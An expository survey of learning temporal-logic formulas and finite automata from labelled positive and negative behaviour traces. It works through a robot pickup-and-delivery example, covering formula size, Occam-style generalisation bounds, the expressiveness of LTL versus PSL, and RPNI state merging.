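# Learning human-interpretable descriptions of complex systems from positive and negative examples of their behaviour

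## Behaviour traces, labels and temporal logic

Learning descriptions from labelled behaviour lies between machine learning and formal verification, which checks programs and machines by mathematical proof. Someone records runs of a system, and each run carries the label "positive" if it shows a behaviour of interest and "negative" if it does not. An algorithm then searches for a rule that is true of every positive run and false of every negative one. The rule should be short and plain enough for a person to read. The algorithm works only from the recorded runs, so the system can stay a black box.

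Most researchers write the rule in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Others use finite automata, machines with finitely many states that read a run step by step and accept or reject it.

The most obvious use is debugging. An engineer separates the runs that ended well from those that failed, and a formula that distinguishes the two groups is a candidate explanation of the failure. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) tried this on the leader election protocol of Zookeeper, a coordination service for distributed software, and looked for the causes of inconsistent elections. They also list reverse engineering malware and modernising old software as uses, where there may be no written account of what the program does.

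Learned formulas can also describe the behaviour of agents. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted to recognise an agent by how it performs a task and to explain the verdict. In their test an agent had to complete and ship five orders, and they designed four behaviours, each with its own fixed shipping sequence. One learned formula that scored perfectly amounts to "order 5 stays unshipped until the fact *stacks avail n4* becomes true". This is a simpler fact that happens to distinguish the agent from the other three, not the shipping sequence it followed. Camacho and McIlraith point out that most of their learned formulas were of this kind. Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, aim specifically for formulas that capture how two sets of plans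 differ. Lequen (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, learns formulas that recognise one agent among others across a whole family of planning tasks and that partly describe its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

### Where the problem came from

The oldest root of this work is grammatical inference, which reconstructs a grammar or an automaton from sample strings. Biermann and Feldman surveyed the field as early as 1972. In an early result, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can be sure of settling on the right regular language (a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts) if it sees only strings that belong to the language. Any finite list of examples from an infinite language could also have come from a finite one, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. A negative example helps because it rules out every language that contains it.

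*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) applied the idea to software and named it specification mining. Verification tools need a formal statement of correct behaviour, which programmers seldom write. Ammons and colleagues therefore recorded how working programs used a programming interface, and summarised the frequent patterns as an automaton. For example, they recorded the calls that open a network socket, bind it, listen, accept connections and close it. Their traces had no labels, so they assumed that common behaviour is mostly correct.

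Temporal logic came later. According to Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, the first mining tool to support all formulas of Linear Temporal Logic was Texada, in 2015. Texada needed the user to supply a template, a formula with blanks to fill, and writing a good template requires a good idea of what the data contain. Neider and Gavran removed that requirement in 2018 with an algorithm that searches the whole logic, and a year later Camacho and McIlraith did the same for finite runs. Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, used PSL, a richer language from industry, because Linear Temporal Logic cannot express patterns such as "at every second step". The definitions of trace and formula have hardly changed since, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with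 Uncertainty* (2026) and *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) both start from essentially the same ones.

### Propositions, traces and samples

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one moment of a run. For a robot that fetches and carries objects, p could stand for "the robot picks up an object" and d for "the robot delivers an object". A trace is a recorded run, written as a sequence of steps, each listing the propositions true at that step. Any proposition not listed at a step is false at that step. For example, {p}{d} is a trace of two steps, a pickup followed by a delivery, and {} is a step at which neither happens. Formally, given a finite set 𝒫 of propositions, each step is a subset of 𝒫, and a finite trace is a finite sequence of these subsets. Two propositions allow four steps, {}, {p}, {d} and {p,d}, so there are 4ⁿ traces of length n.

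Someone must choose the propositions before learning starts, and this choice limits what the algorithm can find. If the robot fails whenever its battery runs low, but no proposition records the battery level, then no formula can include it. The algorithm can at best find some other difference between the good and bad runs.

A sample is a pair S = (P, N), where P is a finite set of positive examples and N a finite set of negative examples. The robot's sample, the worked example throughout, has three of each.

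- Positive: u1 = {p}{d}, u2 = {}{p}{}{d}, u3 = {p}{d}{}
- Negative: v1 = {d}{p}, v2 = {p}{}, v3 = {p}{d}{p}

A description is consistent with the sample if every trace in P satisfies it and every trace in N violates it. P and N must therefore have no trace in common, since no formula is both true and false of the same trace. A single misclassified trace disqualifies a formula. This strictness makes sense when the labels are reliable and the examples few, and researchers relax it when the data contain errors. The standard task is to compute a smallest formula consistent with S. The literature calls this passive learning because the algorithm receives a fixed sample and cannot obtain more examples.

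The rule behind the six labels is "every pickup is followed by a delivery". In v1, the robot makes a delivery first, then picks up an object that it never delivers. In v2, it picks up an object and the run ends. In v3, it picks up and delivers one object, then picks up another that it never delivers. The algorithm's input contains only the six sequences and their positive or negative labels, not the rule.

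### Linear Temporal Logic over finite traces

Amir Pnueli proposed Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its formulas combine propositions using temporal operators and the Boolean connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out the exact meaning and peculiarities of LTLf, a variant for runs that end.

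A formula is true or false at a particular step of a trace, where the steps are numbered from 1 to n. A proposition is true at step i if it appears in step i, and the Boolean connectives have their usual meanings. The trace {p}{p}{d} illustrates the temporal operators.

- X φ ("next φ") is true at step i if there is a step i+1 and φ is true there. At step 1 of {p}{p}{d}, X p is true and X d is false.
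- F φ ("eventually φ") is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some later step. F d is true at step 1, because step 3 has a delivery.
- G φ ("always φ") is true at step i if φ is true at step i and at every later step. G p is false at step 1, because step 3 lacks p, while G(p ∨ d) is true.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j equal to or later than i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j. At step 1, p U d is true: the delivery comes at step 3, and steps 1 and 2 both have p. In {p}{}{d} the same formula is false, since step 2 breaks the chain, although F d is still true there.

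A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. X and U are the basic operators. F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ fails at no step.

At the last step of a trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step, so G X φ is false on every finite trace. LTLf therefore has a second operator, the weak next N, which means "if there is a next step, φ is true there". De Giacomo and Vardi also show that some familiar combinations of operators collapse on finite traces. Over infinite runs, G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often. Over a finite trace, G F φ and F G φ both mean only that φ is true at the last step, because no step follows it.

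F also includes the present moment, so a single step {p,d} counts as a pickup followed by a delivery. Adding an X requires the second event to happen at a strictly later step. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula F(o ∧ F X c) in this way for a robot that must visit an office o and afterwards a waste container c.

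### Checking the rule on the six traces

In LTLf the robot's rule is G(p → F d), which means that whenever there is a pickup, there is a delivery at that step or later. The simplest way to check it is to start with p and d and work up to the formulas built from them, writing a 1 for each step at which a subformula is true and a 0 for each step at which it is false. Bathie and colleagues call each subformula's row of bits a characteristic sequence.

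| Trace | Label | p | d | F d | p → F d | G(p → F d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 = {p}{d} | positive | 10 | 01 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| u2 = {}{p}{}{d} | positive | 0100 | 0001 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |
| u3 = {p}{d}{} | positive | 100 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| v1 = {d}{p} | negative | 01 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| v2 = {p}{} | negative | 10 | 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| v3 = {p}{d}{p} | negative | 101 | 010 | 110 | 110 | 000 |

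The first bit of the last column shows whether the formula holds on the whole trace. It is 1 for the three positive traces and 0 for the three negative ones, so the formula is consistent with the sample. In v3, the implication holds at step 1 because the pickup there is followed by a delivery at step 2. The pickup at step 3 has no delivery after it, so the implication fails there, which makes the G formula false at that step and every earlier one. In v2, the formula is false at step 1 but true at step 2, because there are no pickups from step 2 onward.

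Each negative trace excludes a rule that would otherwise look reasonable. F p ∧ F d, "there is a pickup and there is a delivery", is true of all three positive traces and false of v2, but it is also true of v1, where the events occur in the wrong order. F(p ∧ F d), "some pickup has a delivery after it", is correctly false of v1 and v2 but wrongly true of v3. Without v2, the rule "the last step is not a pickup" would fit every remaining trace.

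Formulas of this shape are common and are known as response properties. The catalogue entry *Response Property Pattern* describes them as cause and effect, where every occurrence of the cause must be followed by an occurrence of the effect. Its typical example is a system that must grant a resource after a request. The entry warns against confusing response with precedence, which requires some cause to come before every effect. The trace {d}, in which a robot delivers without ever having picked anything up, satisfies G(p → F d) but violates precedence. The trace {}{}, in which the robot never picks anything up or delivers anything, also satisfies G(p → F d), because it contains no pickup that would require a delivery.

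English readings of formulas can mislead even people who know the logic well. Replacing the G in the robot's rule with F gives F(p → F d), which looks like "eventually a pickup leads to a delivery". But an implication is true wherever its left side is false, so one step without a pickup makes the whole formula true. All six traces contain such a step, so the formula can't separate the positive traces from the negative ones. *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (Roy, 2024) uses a formula of the same form to explain why an office robot sometimes fails to fetch coffee: F((door 1 closed ∨ door 2 closed) → G X ¬coffee). Roy reads this as saying that if the robot eventually finds one of the doors closed, it never collects coffee later. Under the formal semantics, however, the formula is true if both doors are open at any one moment, whether or not the robot collects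 coffee. To match the English sentence, the formula needs G in place of the outer F and, over finite traces, the weak next in place of X. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal reading of U also swaps its two arguments, though their formal definition is correct.

### Runs that never end

Operating systems, network protocols and controllers have no natural last step, so Neider and Gavran, and later Roy and colleagues, use infinite traces as examples. A file cannot hold an infinite sequence, so they use only ultimately periodic traces, written uv^ω, which consist of a finite beginning u followed by a finite, non-empty block v that repeats forever. A robot that idles for one step and then alternates pickups and deliveries forever has the trace {}({p}{d})^ω, which a computer stores as the pair ({}, {p}{d}). The repetition also keeps evaluation finite, because from the second round of v onwards every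 step has the same future as the matching step one round earlier. G(p → F d) means the same on infinite traces, but a trace's label can change if the run continues. The finite trace v2 = {p}{} is negative because the run ends without a delivery. If the robot kept idling forever, the trace {p}({})^ω would still violate the rule, but if it delivered at step 3 and then idled, the trace would satisfy it. A recording that was stopped too early is therefore not a safe negative example of this rule. The choice between finite and infinite traces depends on the use. Roy observes that work on explaining AI systems mostly deals with finite runs, and verification mostly with infinite ones.

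### The size of a formula

The goal is to find a smallest formula, chiefly because people find small formulas easier to read, so we need a measure of size. Neider and Gavran count a formula's distinct subformulas, which are the formulas that occur inside it, including the formula itself. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), Neider and Roy give an example that is (p U G d) ∨ X(G d) in the robot's letters. Its distinct subformulas are p, d, G d, p U G d, X(G d) and the whole formula, so its size is six.

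A formula also has a syntax tree, with its main operator at the root and its propositions at the leaves. The tree of this formula has eight nodes, including two copies of G d with two nodes each. Merging repeated parts turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph, the syntax DAG, in which two arrows lead to a single copy of G d. The DAG has six nodes, one for each distinct subformula.

The difference between the two counts grows quickly with more repetition. Suppose we start with p and, in each round, replace the current formula φ with φ ∧ X φ, where X means "next". This gives p ∧ X p, then (p ∧ X p) ∧ X(p ∧ X p), and so on. Each round adds two nodes to the DAG and more than doubles the size of the tree. After ten rounds, the DAG has 21 nodes and the tree has 3,070.

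Papers measure formula size differently, so their sizes are not always comparable. Raha and colleagues and Bathie and colleagues measure the syntax tree. Camacho and McIlraith count operators, connectives and literals, and treat a negated proposition as one literal, so their formula about order 5 and the stacks has size three, where Neider and Gavran would count four. The robot's rule G(p → F d) has size five, both as a tree and as a DAG, if the language includes the arrow. The grammar of Bathie and colleagues does not include it, so the rule becomes G(¬p ∨ F d), which has size six.

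## Why the smallest consistent formula is sought

A consistent formula is easy to produce and may be worthless. Neider and Gavran give a method that works on any sample. It compares one positive trace with one negative trace and finds the first step at which they differ. The formula uses a chain of X operators to reach that step and a proposition or its negation to express the difference. For u1 = {p}{d} and v2 = {p}{}, the first difference is at step 2, where only u1 has a delivery, so the formula is X d.

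The recipe repeats this for every pair. Against v1 = {d}{p}, u1 differs at step 1, which gives p. The trace v3 = {p}{d}{p} begins with the same two steps as u1 and then goes on, so the difference is that u1 has no third step, or ¬X X true. (Neider and Gavran use infinite traces, where this case cannot arise.) Joining the three pieces with "and" gives a formula that is true of u1 and false of every negative trace. Doing the same for u2 and u3, and joining the results with "or", gives

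(p ∧ X d ∧ ¬X X true) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬d) ∨ (p ∧ X d ∧ X X ¬p).

This formula has 17 distinct subformulas and classifies all six traces correctly, but its three brackets only partially describe u1, u2 and u3. The formula is true of the new trace {}{p}, where the robot never delivers what it picked up, because that trace starts with an idle step as u2 does. It is false of {p}{}{d}, where the robot delivers after a pause. The order of the connectives matters because v2 would satisfy the version printed in the survey by Neider and Roy, which has "or" inside the brackets and "and" between them.

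The recipe does prove that every sample has a consistent formula, so a search through sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on must end.

### Three arguments for small formulas

Roy and colleagues give three reasons for seeking a formula of minimal size. The requirement rules out formulas that merely list the differences between the traces. Small formulas are also easier for people to interpret, and they tend to classify new traces correctly.

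The argument about listing is sound for large samples, where the list becomes long, but it fails for tiny ones. If the sample contains only u1 and v2, the recipe's answer X d has size two, and no smaller formula fits. The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Roy and colleagues draw. Any size limit well below the length of the list would exclude the list, so the argument gives a reason to want a small formula, but not necessarily the smallest.

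Researchers usually assert that smaller formulas are easier to read. Neider and Gavran (2018) and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) both do so without testing it on readers. Factors other than size may also make a formula hard to read. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) limits how deeply temporal operators may be nested, on the grounds that people find more than three levels hard to interpret. F(p → F d), which is easy to misread, is the same size as the robot's rule G(p → F d).

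### Why a short formula is unlikely to fit by luck

The argument about generalisation has a mathematical version based on counting. Suppose that the sample traces are independent random draws from the same source as all future traces, and that every label is correct. Let H be a finite set of formulas chosen before looking at the data. A formula's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new trace.

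Take a formula whose error is greater than ε. It classifies one random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m traces in the sample with probability below (1 − ε)^m. H contains at most |H| such bad formulas, so the probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is at most

|H| · (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| · e^(−εm).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in H that fits the sample has an error of at most

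ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Course notes from Princeton University prove the theorem in this form. The classic result of this kind is *Occam's razor* (1987), which shows that efficiently finding a nearly smallest consistent hypothesis is enough for efficient learning.

The propositions p and d, the one-place operators ¬, X, F and G, and the two-place operators ∧, ∨, → and U yield 2,682 formulas whose syntax tree has at most five nodes. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the bound requires (ln 2,682 + ln 20) / 0.1, or 109 traces. Raising the limit to ten nodes gives about 85 million formulas, but 213 traces are then enough. The number of formulas grows exponentially with size, roughly as 7^k for size k with the operators counted in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number.

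When a learner tries one formula size after another, the size at which it will stop is not known in advance. The learner can allow for this by splitting δ across the sizes, with half for size one, a quarter for size two and so on. At size five, this raises the number of traces required from 109 to 144.

The bound is useless for the robot's six traces, since it only limits the error to 182%. The theorem also assumes that traces are drawn at random, but the robot's were not, and real samples often aren't either. Neider and Gavran's 40 Zookeeper traces were reorderings of just two schedules, so the theorem does not limit their formula's error on a third. Even when the theorem applies, it limits only the error rate, and a wrong rule can have a low one. For example, if the robot rarely picks up two objects in one run, a rule that ignores second pickups can err very rarely.

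There is also some direct evidence. Neider and Gavran labelled random traces with common LTL patterns, then learned formulas from small subsets of the traces. Often one of the learned formulas was the pattern that had produced the labels. However, those patterns were short, which favours a learner that prefers short formulas.

### Is it simplicity or scarcity?

The derivation relies only on H containing few formulas, not on those formulas being short. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this objection to Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that any set with the same number of hypotheses would give the same results. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) gives an example that numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of data points. Most of these rules are enormous, but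 the set is small enough that the same kind of guarantee applies.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, accept that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they defend searching by size on practical grounds. An arbitrary small set of hypotheses will probably not contain the right rule, whereas a search that keeps raising the size limit eventually reaches every rule without prior knowledge of it. I find this the most convincing case for searching by size, though it does not single out the smallest formula either, because the bound covers every consistent formula within the limit.

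Other ways of choosing among consistent descriptions can fail to generalize. *Extremal Fitting CQs do not Generalize* (2023) studies conjunctive queries, a basic kind of database query. It proves that an algorithm cannot learn from a reasonable number of examples if it always returns the most specific consistent query. In the proof, the returned query mislabels every example of a certain kind that was not in the sample.

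### The robot's traces, a few at a time

Suppose that the learner first sees only u1 = {p}{d} and u2 = {}{p}{}{d} as positive examples, and v1 = {d}{p} and v2 = {p}{} as negative ones. No formula of size one fits, because u2 starts with an idle step and so satisfies neither p nor d. At size two there are eight formulas to check, each with one operator and one proposition. ¬p, X p, G p and G d are false of u1, and X d is false of u2. F p and F d are true of v1, and ¬d is true of v2. (Two-place operators add nothing here, since p ∧ p is just p and p → p is always true.)

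X F d and F G d both have size three and fit the examples, but both are wrong. X F d means "there is a delivery after the first step", while F G d, on finite traces, means "the run ends with a delivery". Neider and Gavran's algorithm does not rank the smallest formulas, so which one the user sees depends on the solver, although the user can ask for others.

Suppose the learner returns X F d. The negative trace v3 = {p}{d}{p} rules this out, because it has a delivery at step 2 and so satisfies the formula. F G d is consistent with v3, because v3 ends with a pickup. But the positive trace u3 = {p}{d}{} rules out F G d, because it ends with an idle step.

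| Formula | Size | u1 (+) | u2 (+) | v1 (−) | v2 (−) | v3 (−) | u3 (+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X F d | 3 | true | true | false | false | true, wrong | true |
| F G d | 3 | true | true | false | false | false | false, wrong |
| F G ¬p | 4 | true | true | false | true, wrong | false | true |
| G(p → F d) | 5 | true | true | false | false | false | true |

No formula below size five fits all six traces. Any formula that fits must contain both p and d. The proposition p alone cannot separate u1 from v2, which have their pickups at the same steps, and d alone cannot separate u3 from v3, which have their deliveries at the same steps. In a formula of size four or less, p and d leave room for at most two operators, and one of them must join p and d.

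The traces u3 and v3 differ only in the pickup at the end of v3. If the outermost operator takes two arguments, as in p → F d, the formula has the same truth value on both traces. If it takes one argument, which joins p and d directly, as in G(p → d), the formula either has the same value on both traces or is false on u3. So none of these formulas fits. G(p → F d) does, and checking the remaining combinations shows that it is the only formula of size five that does.

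Each label rules out exactly the candidate formulas that misclassify that trace. If the learner had chosen F G d at the start, v3 would not have changed its choice. The most useful next trace is one on which the remaining candidates disagree, and some algorithms search for such a trace to be labelled next.

More positive traces may not rule out an uninformative formula. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, consider a program in which two processes share a resource. From one positive trace, an existing learner may return the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction". Process 0 starts there in every run, so further positive traces never refute the formula. Their tool lets the user restrict the form of the answer. When they asked for a rule of the form "always …" that mentions the shared section of the code as much as possible,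 the tool returned the rule that the two processes are never in that section together.

### What a finite sample can settle

No finite sample can single out one formula among all formulas of the logic. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) illustrates this by comparing F d, which means "eventually d", with a finite disjunction d ∨ X d ∨ X X d ∨ …. If the disjunction extends beyond the longest trace in the sample, the two formulas agree on every trace in the sample.

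Searching by size avoids this problem. Only finitely many formulas are as small as the right one, and each that differs from it in meaning misclassifies some trace. Once the sample contains such a trace for each of these formulas, the learner returns the right formula or an equivalent one, and adding more correctly labelled traces does not change this. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has such a sample for a suitable learner. They use an enumeration method that goes back to Gold, though it may need exponentially many examples. For the robot, six traces are enough. This all requires correct labels. When the data contain errors, a shorter formula that misclassifies a few traces can be better.

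### Size depends on the operators

A formula is small or large only relative to a language. Sterkenburg points out that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex. The robot's first four traces show how changing the language can change the preferred explanation of the same data. If F and G are not operators in their own right and the learner must build them from U, X F d becomes X(true U d), with size four, while F G d becomes true U ¬(true U ¬d), with size six, so the two no longer tie. If instead the language has a special operator for "at the last step", then "the run ends with a delivery" has size two and is smaller than every rival.

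The smallest LTL formula that separates two traces can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest PSL formula that does so. Roy and colleagues construct pairs of traces in which p holds for 2n steps before first failing in one trace and for 2n + 1 steps in the other. A PSL formula of fixed size separates each pair, but they show that an LTL formula must have size at least 2n.

The counting bound still holds despite this objection, if someone fixes the language before seeing the data. A richer language has more formulas of each size. Adding a fifth one-place operator to the robot's language raises the number of formulas with at most five nodes from 2,682 to 4,474, and the number of traces needed from 109 to 115. The choice of operators therefore has little effect on how many traces are needed, but it can determine which of several consistent rules a person reads.

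## What each description language can express

Some rules can't be written in a given language. LTL can express the order of events well, but it is poor at counting. The formula X X X p means that p is true at step 4, and changing the number of X operators gives any other fixed step. But no LTL formula means "p is true at every second step" if p may be true or false at the steps in between. Wolper (1983) proved this in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*. His practical example is a program that must check some condition every n steps and may also check it at other times.

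The formula p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p) does not express the property that p is true at every second step, because it requires p to alternate strictly between true and false, starting with true. It is false of the trace in which p is always true, although p is true at every second step of that trace.

Wolper's proof uses infinite traces in which p fails exactly once. Let T(i) be the trace in which p is true for i steps, false at step i + 1 and true ever after. If a formula nests its X operators at most k deep, it has the same truth value on every T(i) with i greater than k. The reasoning goes from small formulas to large ones:

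- The formula p is true on all these traces, and the Boolean connectives cannot create a difference where their parts have none.
- X φ is true of T(i) exactly if φ is true of T(i − 1), so each nested X uses up one step of the margin.
- Evaluating φ U ψ on T(i) means removing steps from the front, which gives T(i − 1), T(i − 2) and so on. Both φ and ψ keep the same truth value along this stretch, so its length makes no difference.

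Any formula that might express the rule has the same value on two such traces if both gaps come late enough. But when one gap is at an even step and the other at an odd step, the rule is true of one trace and false of the other, so the formula does not express the rule.

LTL can define exactly the star-free sets of finite traces, according to a theorem given in *Languages recognised by finite semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020). A set of traces is star-free if it can be built from finite sets by union, concatenation and complement, without the Kleene star, which allows any number of repetitions. Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) attribute the steps of the theorem to Hans Kamp, who proved that temporal logic defines the same sets as first-order logic over the positions of a trace, and to Robert McNaughton, who proved that first-order logic defines exactly the star-free sets.

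The robot's rule, G(p → F d), can be expressed using complement instead of star. A run breaks the rule if it consists of anything, then a step with a pickup and no delivery, then only steps without a delivery. "Anything" is the complement of the empty set, and "only steps without a delivery" is the complement of "anything, then a step with a delivery, then anything". The complement of the whole pattern is the set of runs that satisfy the rule.

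An LTL learner gives no warning when LTL cannot express the true rule. Every sample has an LTL formula consistent with it, so the learner returns one anyway. For example, if the true rule is "p holds at every even-numbered step" and all the traces have five steps, the formula X p ∧ X X X p fits every label but, unlike the true rule, does not require p at step 6.

### Regular expressions inside formulas

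PSL removes this limit with the triggers operator, written ρ ↦ φ, where ρ is a regular expression and φ a formula. The expression ρ combines conditions on single steps through choice (+), concatenation (∘) and repetition (*). Roy and colleagues define the operator as follows: a trace satisfies ρ ↦ φ if, for every i ≥ 1 such that the first i steps match ρ, φ is true at step i. The condition tt is true of every step, so (tt∘tt)* matches the beginnings of even length. The formula

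(tt∘tt)* ↦ p

therefore requires p at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, and leaves the other steps free. With this operator PSL can define every ω-regular property, the counterpart for infinite traces of what finite automata accept.

The formula φ applies to the last step of the match, not to the step after it. If no beginning of the trace matches ρ, the whole formula is true whatever φ is, just as an implication is true when its left side is false.

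Both details matter for the pairs of traces mentioned earlier, in which the positive example is {p}^(2n+1){}({p})^ω and the negative one is {p}^(2n){}({p})^ω. The PSL formula (p∘p)* ↦ X p separates every such pair, while LTL formulas have to grow with n.

For n = 1, the positive trace begins {p}{p}{p}{} and the negative one {p}{p}{}. In both, the only non-empty beginning that matches (p∘p)* is the first two steps. X p must then be true at step 2, so p must be true at step 3. This holds only in the positive trace, so the formula is consistent. The preprint by Roy and colleagues swaps the two traces, which would make the formula wrong on both, but the version in the conference proceedings has them right. The result requires n ≥ 1 because for n = 0 no non-empty beginning matches in either trace, and the formula is true of both.

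The lower bound for LTL follows from Wolper's theorem. The two traces are T(2n + 1) and T(2n), so a formula that separates them must nest at least 2n X operators. These operators give at least 2n distinct subformulas, and the innermost one applies to one more, so the size is at least 2n + 1. A chain of 2n X operators followed by p reaches this bound, since it tests whether p is true at step 2n + 1.

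The PSL formula has size five for every n, so it is longer than X X p at n = 1, the same size as the corresponding chain of X operators at n = 2, and shorter from n = 3 onwards. For n = 3, both formulas rely on a single difference between the traces, which is that p is true at step 7 in one and false in the other. The PSL formula is shorter because it uses a loop instead of counting. It also suggests a pattern of pairs, but two traces are very weak evidence for that pattern.

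To test how often the richer language helps in practice, Roy and colleagues generated 390 samples from kinds of PSL formulas that engineers commonly use and gave their learner 30 minutes for each. It ran out of time on 56%, leaving about 170. It returned a formula containing a regular expression for 68 samples and recovered the exact original for 40. Its formula was smaller than the LTL learner's in 52 cases. On 1,217 samples generated from LTL patterns, it mostly returned plain LTL formulas of the same size as the LTL learner's, so the extra operators generally did not complicate the formulas when they weren't needed.

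### Automata

A DFA can express every rule that needs only a fixed amount of memory. It has an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and possible step. It accepts a trace if following the trace from the initial state ends in an accepting state. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, measure a DFA's size by its number of states and note that LTLf can express only some of the rules that DFAs can.

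The automaton for the robot's rule has two states, "clear" and "owing". It starts in "clear", which is the only accepting state. A step {p} moves it from "clear" to "owing", and a further {p} leaves it there. After any step with a delivery, {d} or {p,d}, it is in "clear". The empty step {} doesn't change the state. On u1 = {p}{d} the automaton goes to "owing" and back to "clear", so it accepts. On v3 = {p}{d}{p} it ends in "owing" and rejects.

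Automata also provide a test for whether LTL can express a rule. According to *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025), a set of traces is star-free exactly if its smallest DFA is counter-free, meaning that no block of steps, when repeated, takes the automaton round a cycle of two or more states. The robot's automaton passes, since repeating any block soon leaves it in one state. For "p at every second step", the smallest DFA has one accepting state for odd positions, another for even positions, and a rejecting state for runs that have already broken the rule. This automaton fails the test because the step {p} takes it from the first accepting state to the second and back again.

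Which notation is shorter depends on the behaviour being described. Suppose ten kinds of object each have their own pickup and delivery propositions, and the robot must obey the same rule for each kind. The LTL formula joins ten copies of the rule and has size 59, while the smallest DFA needs 1,024 states, one for each set of deliveries that may still be due. Translating a DFA into a formula can increase the size even more. *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* cites a construction by Thomas Wilke that turns a counter-free DFA into a first-order formula whose size can be doubly exponential in that of the automaton.

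The two notations also differ in what a reader has to do. Someone who knows no logic can follow a trace through the diagram of a small automaton, but has to infer the rule from the diagram. A learned automaton's states are numbered rather than named, so the reader also has to work out which state means "owing".

### Learning an automaton by merging states

The classic method for learning DFAs is RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. Guha, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, describe it in three stages.

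1. The algorithm builds a tree from the positive examples, with one state for each beginning of an example. A state is accepting if an example ends there. At this point the automaton accepts the positive examples and nothing else.
2. It goes through the pairs of states in a fixed order, from short beginnings to long ones, and tries to merge each pair. If the merged state has two successors for the same step, it merges those as well, until every step again has only one successor.
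3. It keeps a merge if the resulting automaton still rejects every negative example, and otherwise undoes it.

Merging is what generalises. A merge can create a loop, and a loop lets the automaton accept traces of any length.

For the robot's six traces, the tree has eight states. If {} comes before {p} and {p} before {d} in the order, these are the merges that matter:

| States to merge | Check against the negative examples | Result |
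|---|---|---|
| after {} and the start | rejects all three | keep |
| after {p} and the start | rejects all three | keep |
| after {p}{d} and the start | accepts v2 = {p}{} | undo |
| after {p}{d}{} and after {p}{d} | rejects all three | keep |

Two states remain. The first loops on {} and {p} and moves to the second on {d}. The second is accepting. It loops on {} and has no other arrows, so any other step there means rejection. The automaton classifies all six traces correctly, but its rule is "exactly one delivery, and no pickup after it", so it rejects {p}{d}{p}{d}, in which the robot delivers both objects, and {}{}, in which it has nothing to deliver.

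The positive examples contain no run with two deliveries, so the tree has no arrows from which to build one. Adding {}, {d} and {p}{p}{d} as positive examples and {p}{p} as a negative one fixes this, and the same procedure then ends with "clear" and "owing" and the correct arrows between them. The arrow for {p,d} is still missing because that step never occurs in the examples.

According to *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data*, RPNI runs in polynomial time, and for every regular language there is a sample of moderate size from which it returns the right automaton. However, someone with an arbitrary sample cannot tell whether it is such a sample. Guha and colleagues add that the result may not be the smallest DFA consistent with the sample.

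Choosing the smallest automaton would not identify the correct one here either. The correct automaton and a copy that starts in "owing" instead of "clear" both have two states and fit the six traces, but the copy also requires at least one delivery. Only one LTL formula of size five fits the same traces, so whether this sample is enough depends on the description language.

The order of the merges matters too, because an early mistake restricts all later ones. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes evidence-driven state merging, a refinement by Kevin Lang and colleagues that scores every possible merge and performs the best one first.

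With suitable examples, RPNI can find rules that no LTL learner could return. Haneef (2024), in *Review of Automaton Learning Algorithms with Polynomial Complexity*, gives an example with positive strings a, ab, bab and abaa and negative string baa. Merging the state reached after a with the start state would make the automaton accept baa, so RPNI keeps them separate. Later merges leave an automaton with two states, which switches state on every a and stays in the same state on every b. It accepts the strings with an odd number of a's, a counting rule that LTL cannot express.

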